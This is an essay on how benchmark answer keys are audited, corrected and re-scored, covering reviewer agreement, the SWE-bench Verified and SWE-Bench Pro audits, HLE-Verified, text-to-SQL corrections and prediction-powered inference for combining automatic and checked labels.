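Model drafts seem to save more time when people have to change less of them. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports a time saving of about 65% when a model tagged stories first and people verified the tags. The model's agreement with people (0.79) was close to people's agreement with one another (0.87). Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) put the saving from model-drafted solutions at about 20% in *OMIBench*, a test built from science-olympiad problems.

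In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), a study of labelling the meanings that words evoke, annotators kept and improved parts of 65% of the machine's annotation sets and wrote another 17.5% from scratch. Speed was not the main argument for assistance in that study. Faster work also isn't evidence of good checking, since reviewers can work fastest by approving everything.

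### How many reviewers, and how often they err

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, but the benefit depends on how the project combines their verdicts. In an invented example, each reviewer catches 60% of wrong labels and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the reviewers err independently.

| Rule for rejecting a label | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
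| One reviewer rejects it | 60% | 10% |
| Any of three reject it | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of three reject it | 65% | 3% |
| All three reject it | 22% | 0.1% |

A majority vote mainly protects correct labels and catches few extra errors. Letting any one reviewer reject a label catches far more errors but also rejects many correct labels. This suits a builder who has enough items to discard the doubtful ones. If items are scarce, an adjudicator can look at each rejection. Adding reviewers helps less than the table suggests when they tend to miss the same errors.

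In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how often careful reviewers make mistakes. They examined human labels in 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement. Models selected 344 of the 1,749 items for review. Two of the paper's authors then read a model's reasoning on each selected item and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything in the item was debatable.

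The two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the items. On 106 items, they disagreed about whether the reasoning was correct although neither saw anything debatable, so at least one of them had made a mistake or overlooked an ambiguity on each. The reviewers re-examined these items and, according to the paper's appendix, revised 65 of the 106 annotations. The main text instead gives 65 as the size of a further group of items they re-examined, so the exact number of revisions is uncertain. The reviewers were researchers checking their own project, and they spent about four minutes on each item.

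Both reviewers also read the same argument from the model. If it misled both of them, they agreed, and nothing flagged the item for the second pass. Judging an argument helps reviewers find the relevant evidence in a long document, but finding shared mistakes would require a blind check of some of the items they agreed on.

Rechecking a sample takes less work than a full second review. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a coding benchmark, annotators checked 946 verdicts by an automatic judge. A second researcher redid 48 instances blind and found one discrepancy. The 95% Wilson interval for the discrepancy rate is 0.4% to 10.9%, so the reviewers' true error rate could still be substantial. The OMIBench team has someone other than the original annotator audit every problem, then checks a random 5% each week to catch declining standards.

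### "Unsure" answers and disputes

Reviewers who can answer only "right" or "wrong" must put ambiguous items in one group or the other. In Seo and colleagues' study, an item counted as mislabelled only if both reviewers judged the model's reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable. After the second pass, 117 of the 344 items were mislabelled, 68 were model errors and 159 were ambiguous. Without the question about debatable points, many of those 159 would have entered the corrected benchmark with labels that another reader could reasonably dispute.

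The knee X-rays show the same risk. The original labels gave a definite answer for all 50 images, but nearly half of the images fell in the range that the radiology panel considered uncertain.

Some disagreements can't be resolved by adding experts. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, asked experts to compare GPT-4's labels with human ones on texts by people describing personal problems. The labels marked habits of biased thinking, such as drawing a broad conclusion from one failure. The experts agreed so little with one another that the comparison favoured neither set of labels. On such items, an adjudicator's ruling creates a convention, so it is better to record the disagreement than to present the ruling as a correction.

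Where an item does have a right answer, reviewers can reach it most simply by discussion, but the outcome can vary from case to case. In the knee study, the panel settled its disagreements through discussion, and some images with identical initial ratings ended up with different final grades. Written rules make the results easier to repeat. Reviewers can also send disputes to a more senior person, as the WhoSaidIt project did.

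*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) has a model adjudicate facts drawn from clinical-trial documents. Human experts review the cases where the model has low confidence, and a random sample of the data to check the model's rulings.

In programming, evidence can often settle a dispute. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a training set whose answer keys are tests from project histories. To flag a test as too strict, an AI agent had to write an alternative fix and show that the test rejected it. Two sets of agents, one running on Claude and one on GPT, checked 2,265 tasks.

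On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two sets of agents disagreed or were unsure, each set reviewed the other's fix and the two debated. This cleared 171 tasks. The audit's final verdict was that the tests for 1,091 tasks rejected valid work. Both sets of agents confirmed this for 963 of the tasks, and the other 128 are listed as contested. Running the code proves that a test rejects a particular fix, but deciding whether the fix is a valid solution takes judgement, and here models made that decision.

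### What to record

A useful record keeps the reviewer's first answer separate from the final one and notes what the reviewer saw in between. Baltay and colleagues could tell helpful advice from harmful advice only because they had both answers for every image. The record should also include the original label, the reviewer's confidence, the reason and evidence for any change, and who settled any dispute. Later reviewers can then reopen one decision without repeating the whole audit.

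Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should appear without such an audit trail. For coding benchmarks, Ganhotra wants the trail to include the audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, and checks for leaked solutions.

### SWE-bench: three reviewers per task

SWE-bench provides the best-documented evidence of what human review catches. Its tasks come from problem reports, called issues, that developers resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The projects' own tests, which the model doesn't see, serve as the automatic answer key. Some fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, and others check that the rest of the software still works. A solution has to pass them all.

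The tests were written to check one particular change, so they can reject other correct ones. OpenAI recruited 93 experienced Python developers to look for such faults in 1,699 randomly chosen tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each developer first had to pass a test built from 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions.

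OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or 3, so a single reviewer could remove a task. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the hardest as possible and picking the rest at random. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set.

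Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), so at least 16% of the full 500 have serious faults. Because the audit checked only failures, it could easily have missed tests that accept wrong solutions.

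OpenAI sorted most of the faults into two types. Narrow tests, found in 49 of the audited tasks, require details of the original solution that a correct solution needn't share. In one task from the pylint project, the issue is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to read the type hints in Python code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. A solution that does everything described in the issue but names its helper differently fails with an import error before the tests check any behaviour.

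Wide tests, found in 26 tasks, check for work that the issue doesn't request. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the only bug described in the issue is that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero in certain cases. The developers' change had fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

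### Why the first review missed them

Three reviewers with a strict rule probably caught most of the faults. They removed about 1,160 tasks and missed at least 82 faulty ones, so they caught at most about 93%. This is close to the rate for three reviewers who each catch 60% in the example above. But so many of the original tasks were faulty that even the small share they missed made up a sixth of the final set.

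Some misses have specific causes. Reviewers had time to get to know each project but weren't necessarily experts in it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) identifies two recurring mistakes in human annotations of such tasks. Annotators passed issues whose key information was behind an external link, which a model without internet access can't open. They also passed tests that require an exact error message the issue doesn't give.

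The way the reviewers worked probably contributed too. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them that each issue came with a change that solved it and the tests for that change. The name `get_annotation` looks natural to someone who reads it in both the fix and the tests, and the fault becomes obvious only when someone writes a different solution. This is a form of anchoring on the original solution rather than on a suggested label.

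In August 2024 the leading agents solved only 20% of SWE-bench, so one more failure was weak evidence that a task was flawed. By 2026, models were routinely producing alternative solutions. When a strong model repeatedly fails a task with code that appears to do what the issue asks, the test may be wrong.

Stronger models could also pass tests that they should have failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. This kind of contamination raises w in the earlier notation. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

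### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

Within months, OpenAI had audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI ran an automatic filter on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

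In one review, AI agents explored each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five trained engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the issue, the tests and the original solution before they could see the automatic analysis, and OpenAI escalated their disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

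The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories the agents had assigned.

It isn't clear which review was more accurate. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, with no sound tasks mixed in, so the audit can't show how often they would call a sound task broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults there would add to the total. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

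Models can pass some "broken" tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only the sound ones scores at most 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 42% of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, the model may have guessed the missing detail or remembered the original code.

Others have since found more faulty tasks. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a separate project called SWE-Bench Pro Verified collected 119 tasks that users had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), leaving 642. Its criteria for faults were broader than OpenAI's and included solution details copied into the instructions, which make a task too easy.

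## Correcting, removing or flagging items and scoring again

Once reviewers confirm that an item is faulty, the benchmark's maintainers have to decide whether to correct, remove or flag it. The choice affects what the benchmark measures and whether models have to answer again.

### Options for a faulty item

| Option | Suits an item where | Effect on what the benchmark measures | Saved answers still usable? |
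|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the label | The question is sound but the key is wrong | None | Yes |
| Accept several answers | More than one answer is defensible | The item gets easier | Yes |
| Mark it unanswerable | The question lacks necessary information | The item now tests whether a model notices the gap | Only if the instructions already allowed that answer |
| Repair the question | A small edit would give it one clear answer | Little, if the edit is small | No |
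| Remove it | No repair is practical | Fewer items, often with a different mix of subjects and difficulty | Yes, for the remaining items |
| Move it to an uncertain set | Reviewers can't settle the answer | The main score covers only settled items | Yes |

*HLE-Verified* is a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects with answers written by people. It contains both new labels and repaired questions. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that a target model accepts or rejects. The question is how often the target accepts if the two models are identical. The key gave a rate below 1 because graphics chips can round the same calculation in slightly different ways. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm. In a chemistry question,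 wrong molecular masses made the equations impossible to satisfy. A new key would not have fixed this, so the reviewers corrected the masses.

The MedCalc-Bench audit marked 66 items as unanswerable. Marking items this way is fair only if the prompt allowed models to give that answer, because a model told to give a number will usually give one.

Repairs can also add errors. Spider 2.0-Snow tests text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into an SQL database query, and people wrote its reference queries. Its maintainers reworded 71 of the 121 questions whose reference queries are public. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found that this lowered the share of faulty items only from 66.1% to 62.8% and added errors to six items. One reworded question defines a percentage of motorcyclist deaths as deaths divided by collisions,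 which could exceed 100% if some collisions killed several people.

Removing faulty items avoids the risk of a bad repair, but it can remove a benchmark's hardest questions. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, it removed 14% of the problems in the hardest tier and less than 2% of the others. Guo found that a strict clean-up of a set of difficult ImageNet images raised the average accuracy of 36 models from 22% to 44%. The set contained 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 other classifiers had misclassified. The clean-up kept only the 444 images on which two human relabellings agreed that the picture shows the labelled object and no other ImageNet class. Wrong labels account for part of the increase, since 48% of the models' errors on the full set were on wrongly labelled images. But the clean-up also removed every correctly labelled picture of several objects, and those may be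 harder to classify.

Sometimes reviewers can tell that labels are wrong but not which ones. In PolicyGuardBench, models judge whether a recorded series of actions broke a policy. Its stricter test set has 60 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, calculated that any model that gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of these labels. Nothing in the inputs shows which labels to change, so Xiao and Cai proposed no replacements.

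*HLE-Verified* keeps uncertain items in a separate set, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Among the items that failed the first check, reviewers marked roughly 67% to 77% of the problem statements in physics, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences as uncertain, compared with under 8% in mathematics and in biology and medicine. Leaving out the uncertain set would therefore shift the exam towards mathematics, biology and medicine.

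### Re-scoring the same answers

Re-scoring means grading the same saved answers twice, once with the old key and once with the corrected one. This is a clean ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Because the models don't answer again, random variation between runs can't contribute to the difference in scores.

Xiao and Cai re-scored answers to the 300 tasks of RuleArena Tax, in which a model works out how much tax someone owes. The program that computed the answer key ignored an instruction to enter zero wherever the subtraction on line 22 of the form gives a negative number. In one task, 7,102 minus 8,192 gave −1,090, so the key listed a refund of $387 instead of a bill of $703. Applying the rule changed the key for 27 of the 300 tasks.

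| Model | Correct under old key | Correct under new key | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 25 | 0 |

The ranking stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to 4, because Gemma had been right on almost all of the items whose answer key was wrong. The one answer Haiku lost had matched the old key only because Haiku's mistakes cancelled out.

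For a clean comparison, the questions, instructions, saved answers, grading software and set of items must all stay the same. In coding benchmarks, the saved answer is code, so developers can run it against repaired tests as long as the task description hasn't changed.

Changing the set of items can change scores even when no label changes. The official grader for ConditionalQA, a test of answering questions about policy documents, skips any question missing from a model's answer file. Xiao and Cai gave their three models 285 questions. Gemma's file lacked 53 answers, and the model scored 58.0% on the remaining 232 questions. GPT-6 Luna's file lacked 24, and that model scored 52.3%. When missing answers were counted as wrong, Gemma's score fell to 47.2% and Luna's to 47.9%, which reversed their order. Xiao and Cai therefore want anyone who excludes items to report both the original and the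 reduced number.

If a grader and some labels are corrected at the same time, a gain that came from the grader can also easily be credited to the labels. The grader for a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, deleted decimal points before reading an amount, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting the grader raised the number of accepted answers for each of three models from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91, although the models' answers and the labels had not changed.

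In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), models judged whether short programs met their requirements, and had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. They rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct under the original labels, and 5.9% after an audit based mainly on running tests. New labels explain only part of this fall, because the audit also excluded programs that the tests couldn't settle and counted repeated programs only once. The last round of checks looked for defects only in supposedly correct programs that a model had rejected, which favours a lower figure, just as checking only a model's failures inflates its score.

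The method of correction can greatly affect scores. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a classifier kept failing, has human labels, and about half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo re-scored that half in two ways. The lenient version accepts both the old label and any classes that relabellers found in the image. With this version, the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. The strict version accepts only the classes that relabellers found, and covers the 87% of images that contain at least one ImageNet class. On those images, the same model rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be chance (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2 points).

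The strict version marked as right 26% of the answers that the old key had marked wrong, which added about 9.3 points. It also marked as wrong 13% of those the old key had marked right, removing about 8.4 points that the model had gained from wrong labels. Lenient scoring adds the first group but doesn't remove the second, so it overstates how much wrong labels had lowered the model's score.

### When the question changes too

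After a question is edited, the model has to answer it again, because its saved answer was to the old wording. The new score then differs from the old one because of the new answer key, the new wording and random variation between runs, and comparing the two scores doesn't show how much each contributed.

Jin and Zhu partly separated them. They drew 100 random examples from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark with human-written questions and reference queries. They corrected 48 of them, replacing 41 reference queries and rewording 19 questions. In six cases a wrong query could return the right result by chance, so they also added records to the database to make such a query return a wrong result. They tested 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original examples, on a version with only the reference queries corrected, and on the fully corrected version.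 The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100 and the rank for some of the systems.

| System | Original | Corrected queries only | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1st) | 69 (13th) | 71 (7th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2nd) | 71 (7th) | 69 (11th) |
| GSR | 66 (4th) | 75 (3rd) | 68 (13th) |
| CHESS | 62 (7th) | 80 (1st) | 81 (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14th) | 70 (10th) | 75 (5th) |
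| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 (15th) | 58 (15th) | 52 (16th) |
| Average of all 16 | 62.4 | 70.4 | 70.5 |

Correcting the queries alone accounts for the whole rise in the average score. Editing the questions and database as well left the average unchanged but moved individual systems' scores up or down by several points. GSR gained nine points from the corrected queries, then lost seven after the further edits.

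Some of this change may be unrelated to the corrections. CHESS gained 26 answers and ended up 19 ahead, so it must have lost seven. Only four of those were on corrected examples, and the other three must come from a fresh run or from changes to the database that the examples share.

A corrected answer key also has to fit the questions that the systems were given. In another version, Jin and Zhu gave the systems the original questions but scored them against reference queries that an AI agent had written for repaired questions. The systems averaged 64.6, almost six points lower than with the queries that people had fitted to the original wording.

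### Humanity's Last Exam after correction

*HLE-Verified* is the largest of these corrections. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question and answer, and several strong models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers then kept 668 items unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for items that looked fixable, models suggested more, and internal experts chose or combined these proposals to produce 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 went into the uncertain set.

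Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the comparison of revised items includes only those with a new question or answer. It also leaves out questions with images. Each score is an average over five attempts.

| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Revised items, original | Revised items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
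| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained 7.8 to 11.5 points on the full set and 30 to 40 points on the revised items. No model overtook another on the full set, but GPT-5.2 rose from third to first on the revised items.

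Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, also fell, by 7 to 10 points on the full set. A model that is confidently correct looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so correcting the key improves its measured calibration without any change in the model. On the revised items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

The published figures don't quite agree. The text names eight models, but the results table has seven. DeepSeek's overall gain is 11.5 points in the table and 10.8 in the text. The table also gives Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking identical original scores in both columns, so one row may contain a copying mistake.

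A check supports that suspicion. If scores changed only on the revised items, dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on revised items should give the share of items that were revised, which is the same for every model. The result is 26% for five of the seven models. For Qwen, it is 24% using the table but 26% using the overall gain stated in the text. These mismatches are too small to affect the main result.

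The size of the gains is harder to interpret. Many questions changed, so the comparison is not a pure re-scoring, and clearer questions may be easier. Models also influenced which items were re-examined, because reviewers could reopen an item when several strong models consistently failed it. Reviewers didn't treat agreement among models as proof that a key was right. Experts also screened every item, so the bias is milder than in an audit that looks only at failures, but an error shared by the key and the models was still less likely to get a second look. The models that proposed repairs also saw earlier model answers, which could have shifted some new keys towards the answers that models tend to give.

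HLE's makers have since released their own refined set, HLE-Diamond. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. With 1,000 questions instead of 2,500, the 95% margin of error around a score of 70% grows from about 1.8 points to 2.8.

### When the order changes

In the earlier notation, correcting every wrong key changes a model's score by e(c − w). If the wrong keys had lowered every model's score by about the same amount, correcting them raises all the scores about equally. Two models swap places when the lower-scoring one gains more than the other by a margin larger than the original gap between their scores.

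On HLE, the models' gains differed by at most 3.7 points. Apart from the two models with identical scores, only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 started within three points of each other, and their gains were almost equal. Most HLE questions require free-text answers, so models probably didn't often repeat mistakes in the answer key.

On the BIRD examples, the 16 systems' scores were within 17 points of one another before the answer key changed. After the change, scores moved by anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 19. Some systems made the same mistakes as the annotators. In two examples, the reference query counted duplicate entries separately when it should have counted them once. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake and lost credit for both examples when the key changed, while CHESS counted correctly and gained credit for both.

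Jin and Zhu measured the change in the systems' order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The order on the original 100 examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the order on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. The correlation between the original order and the order after full correction was only 0.32. The systems' published scores give a correlation of about 0.39 when only the reference queries change, so most of the reordering comes from those changes rather than from the reworded questions.

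The individual positions are less certain because each example is worth one point and eight of the 16 systems scored between 68 and 71 after correction. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score rose by two points.

The corrections may also have favoured some systems. The annotators reviewed the examples with an AI agent running on OpenAI's o3, and revised them for up to three rounds to reach agreement with it. The ten systems that run on OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 11.1 points on average, and the other six gained 3.2. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same developer share more errors, since an answer key shaped by one OpenAI model would then somewhat favour another. Another possible explanation is that four of the six other systems use models fine-tuned for SQL, which may have picked up the annotators' habits in training. Two of these lost four points each, but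 the other two gained seven and nine, so neither explanation is clearly right.

ImageNet-Hard falls between these two cases. Guo compared the original and corrected model rankings with Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models keep their order. On a sample of 598 images, with corrections proposed by two judge models, tau was 0.90, meaning about 95% of pairs stayed in the same order. With strict scoring of the ImageNet half, based on human relabelling, tau was 0.93.

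Correcting labels can change other conclusions drawn from a benchmark even when the ranking of models stays stable. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on a harder test and the accuracy predicted from its score on ordinary ImageNet. For 22 models trained on images with captions, Guo found that correcting the answers raised effective robustness on the whole of ImageNet-Hard from −3.7 points to +2.1, which would mean the models did better than predicted instead of worse. On the half with human corrections, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. The human-corrected half is better evidence, because the positive figure relies partly on judge models that missed many wrong labels.

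### Versions and changelogs

Once a benchmark has a corrected edition, scores from the two editions can easily end up in the same table. A new model that scored 45% on the corrected HLE would trail Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 48.2% on the same questions, but would appear to beat it if the table listed Gemini's score of 40.4% on the original edition.

The simplest way to avoid confusing scores from different editions is to give each edition its own name and leaderboard. Scale AI, which built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, removed flagged questions when it finalised the exam at 2,500 items in April 2025, and kept the earlier results on a separate leaderboard called "HLE-preview". Artificial Analysis puts version numbers on many of its tests, such as CritPt v2, and lists the original HLE and the first CritPt among its legacy evaluations. It also numbers the index that combines the tests,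 now at version 5.0, because replacing one test changes what the combined score means.

A benchmark's labels can also change while its name stays the same. Spider 2.0's maintainers updated its reference queries on October 29, 2025, after Jin and Zhu had finished their evaluation. Jin and Zhu state that their 62.8% error rate is for the August 20 version of the files, and they link to that version.

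A changelog is most useful if it lists every changed item with its old and new contents, the reason for the change and the date. It should also show whether the question changed or only the answer key, because that determines which saved answers are still usable. For this reason, Jin and Zhu released two corrected editions of a 500-example subset of BIRD. One corrects only the reference queries, so developers can re-score old answers. The other also repairs the questions, so it requires new runs.

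Re-scoring is possible only if someone kept the models' answers. Companies withdraw old models, and a benchmark's maintainers can't run a withdrawn model again. If they publish the full answers along with each score, they can still apply later corrections to those models' results. Where the questions have changed, they can run a few models on both editions to show how far the scores have shifted, which gives readers some basis for comparing older results with newer ones.

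## Reporting a score when only some labels have been checked

Correcting a whole benchmark, as the HLE-Verified team tried to do, takes people who can read every item. More often, people have checked only a few hundred of a benchmark's thousands of automatic labels, and its builders still have to publish a score.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 automatic labels and reviewers have checked a random 200. A model matches the automatic key on 70.0% of all items. On the 200 checked items, it scores 71.5% by the automatic key (143 items) and 77.5% by the checked key (155 items), because the check changed the marking of 13 answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

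### Three scores for the same model

| Score | Items used | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the automatic key | 10,000 | 70.0% | 0.5 points | 69.1% to 70.9% |
| By the checked key | 200 | 77.5% | 3.0 points | 71.7% to 83.3% |
| Combined | All 10,000, corrected with the 200 | 76.0% | 1.9 points | 72.3% to 79.7% |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random draw of items to another. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

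The automatic key gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong number because wrong labels have lowered the score. More items with the same kinds of error would not raise the score. The checked items avoid this problem, but there are few of them. They are also slightly easier for this model than the full benchmark, since it scores 71.5% on them by the automatic key and 70.0% overall. The combined estimate allows for both their small number and this difference in difficulty.

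Benchmarks with a checked subset often report a score on the full set and a score on the subset, but not the subset's score under the original automatic labels. In one setup, *Peerify* reports that GPT-5-mini scores 28.6% on all 800 partly automatic labels and 25.7% on the 300 that people verified, while o4-mini scores 24.0% and 25.7%. GPT-5-mini leads by 4.6 points on the full set but ties on the verified subset. This could be due to the corrected labels or to the choice of claims, since a score of 25.7% on 300 claims has a standard error of 2.5 points. Separating the two explanations requires each model's score on the same 300 claims under the automatic labels.

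### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average such as accuracy, it matches an older technique from survey sampling called the difference estimator. The procedure has four steps:

1. Grade the model's answers to all N items with the automatic key, and take the average.
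2. Have people check the labels of n items drawn at random.
3. Grade the model on those n items with both keys, and subtract the automatic grade from the checked grade for each item.
4. Add the average of these differences to the score from step 1.

Let f be 1 if the model's answer matches the automatic label and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the checked label. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

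where the first sum covers all the items and the second covers the checked ones. In the example, the average difference is (13 − 1)/200, or 6.0 points, so the estimate is 76.0%.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

and its square root is the standard error. Var(f) is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, which contributes 0.000021 after division by 10,000. The differences are +1 for 13 items, −1 for one and 0 for the other 186, so their variance is 14/200 − 0.06² = 0.0664, which contributes 0.000332. The square root of the sum is 0.0188, or 1.9 points.

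Using the checked items alone, the variance is 0.775 × 0.225/200 and the standard error is 3.0 points. The combined estimate is more precise because most of the differences are zero, so their average varies less than the average grade. Without the automatic labels, reviewers would have to check about 500 items to reach the same precision.

The formula treats the 10,000 items and the 200 checked ones as separate samples, although in this example the 200 are among the 10,000. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), it makes little difference whether the first average covers all the items or only the unchecked ones. Here, the model scores 69.97% on the 9,800 unchecked items.

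The method doesn't assume that the automatic labels are accurate. Bad labels make the differences larger and more variable, which widens the interval.

### When the automatic labels add little

If the automatic labels are poor enough, the combined estimate can be less precise than an estimate from the checked items alone. This happens more easily when models score highly. Suppose a model is right on 95% of items by the checked key, and checking 200 items changes 8% of its grades from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. The standard error would be at least 1.9 percentage points for the combined estimate and 1.5 for the checked items alone.

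A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving the automatic grades a weight, λ:

checked score + λ × (automatic score on all items − automatic score on checked items)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and λ = 0 gives the checked score alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 76.4% with a standard error of 1.7 points.

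Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction, which comes from medical screening. It starts from two rates for an automatic judge. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

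(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the automatic key passes 142 of the 155 right answers and fails 44 of the 45 wrong ones, so the formula gives 75.8%.

This version still works if the checked answers come from a set with a different overall accuracy, provided that the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both sets. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that situation. But by Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time for the corrected score to be more precise than one from the human labels alone, even at the accuracy level where the method works best. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

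### When the checked items are not a simple random sample

The correction assumes that the differences on the checked items are typical of the whole benchmark, which is not true when triage selected those items. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of the 10,000 items, and reviewers check 100 flagged items and 100 unflagged ones. Checking raises the model's grade on 42 of the flagged items and two of the unflagged ones, and lowers none. The plain average difference is 44/200, or 22 points, which would raise the score from 70% to 92%, far too high.

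The remedy is to weight each difference by the number of items it represents. Flagged items had a 1 in 10 chance of being checked, so each checked one counts for 10 items, while unflagged items had a 1 in 90 chance, so each counts for 90. The 42 gains among flagged items and the 2 among unflagged items then represent 420 + 180 = 600 items, which raises the score by 6.0 points, to 76.0%. The standard error is about 1.4 points, less than for the simple random sample, because reviewers spent more of their time where errors were more common. But one more or one fewer gain among the unflagged items would move the score by 0.9 points.

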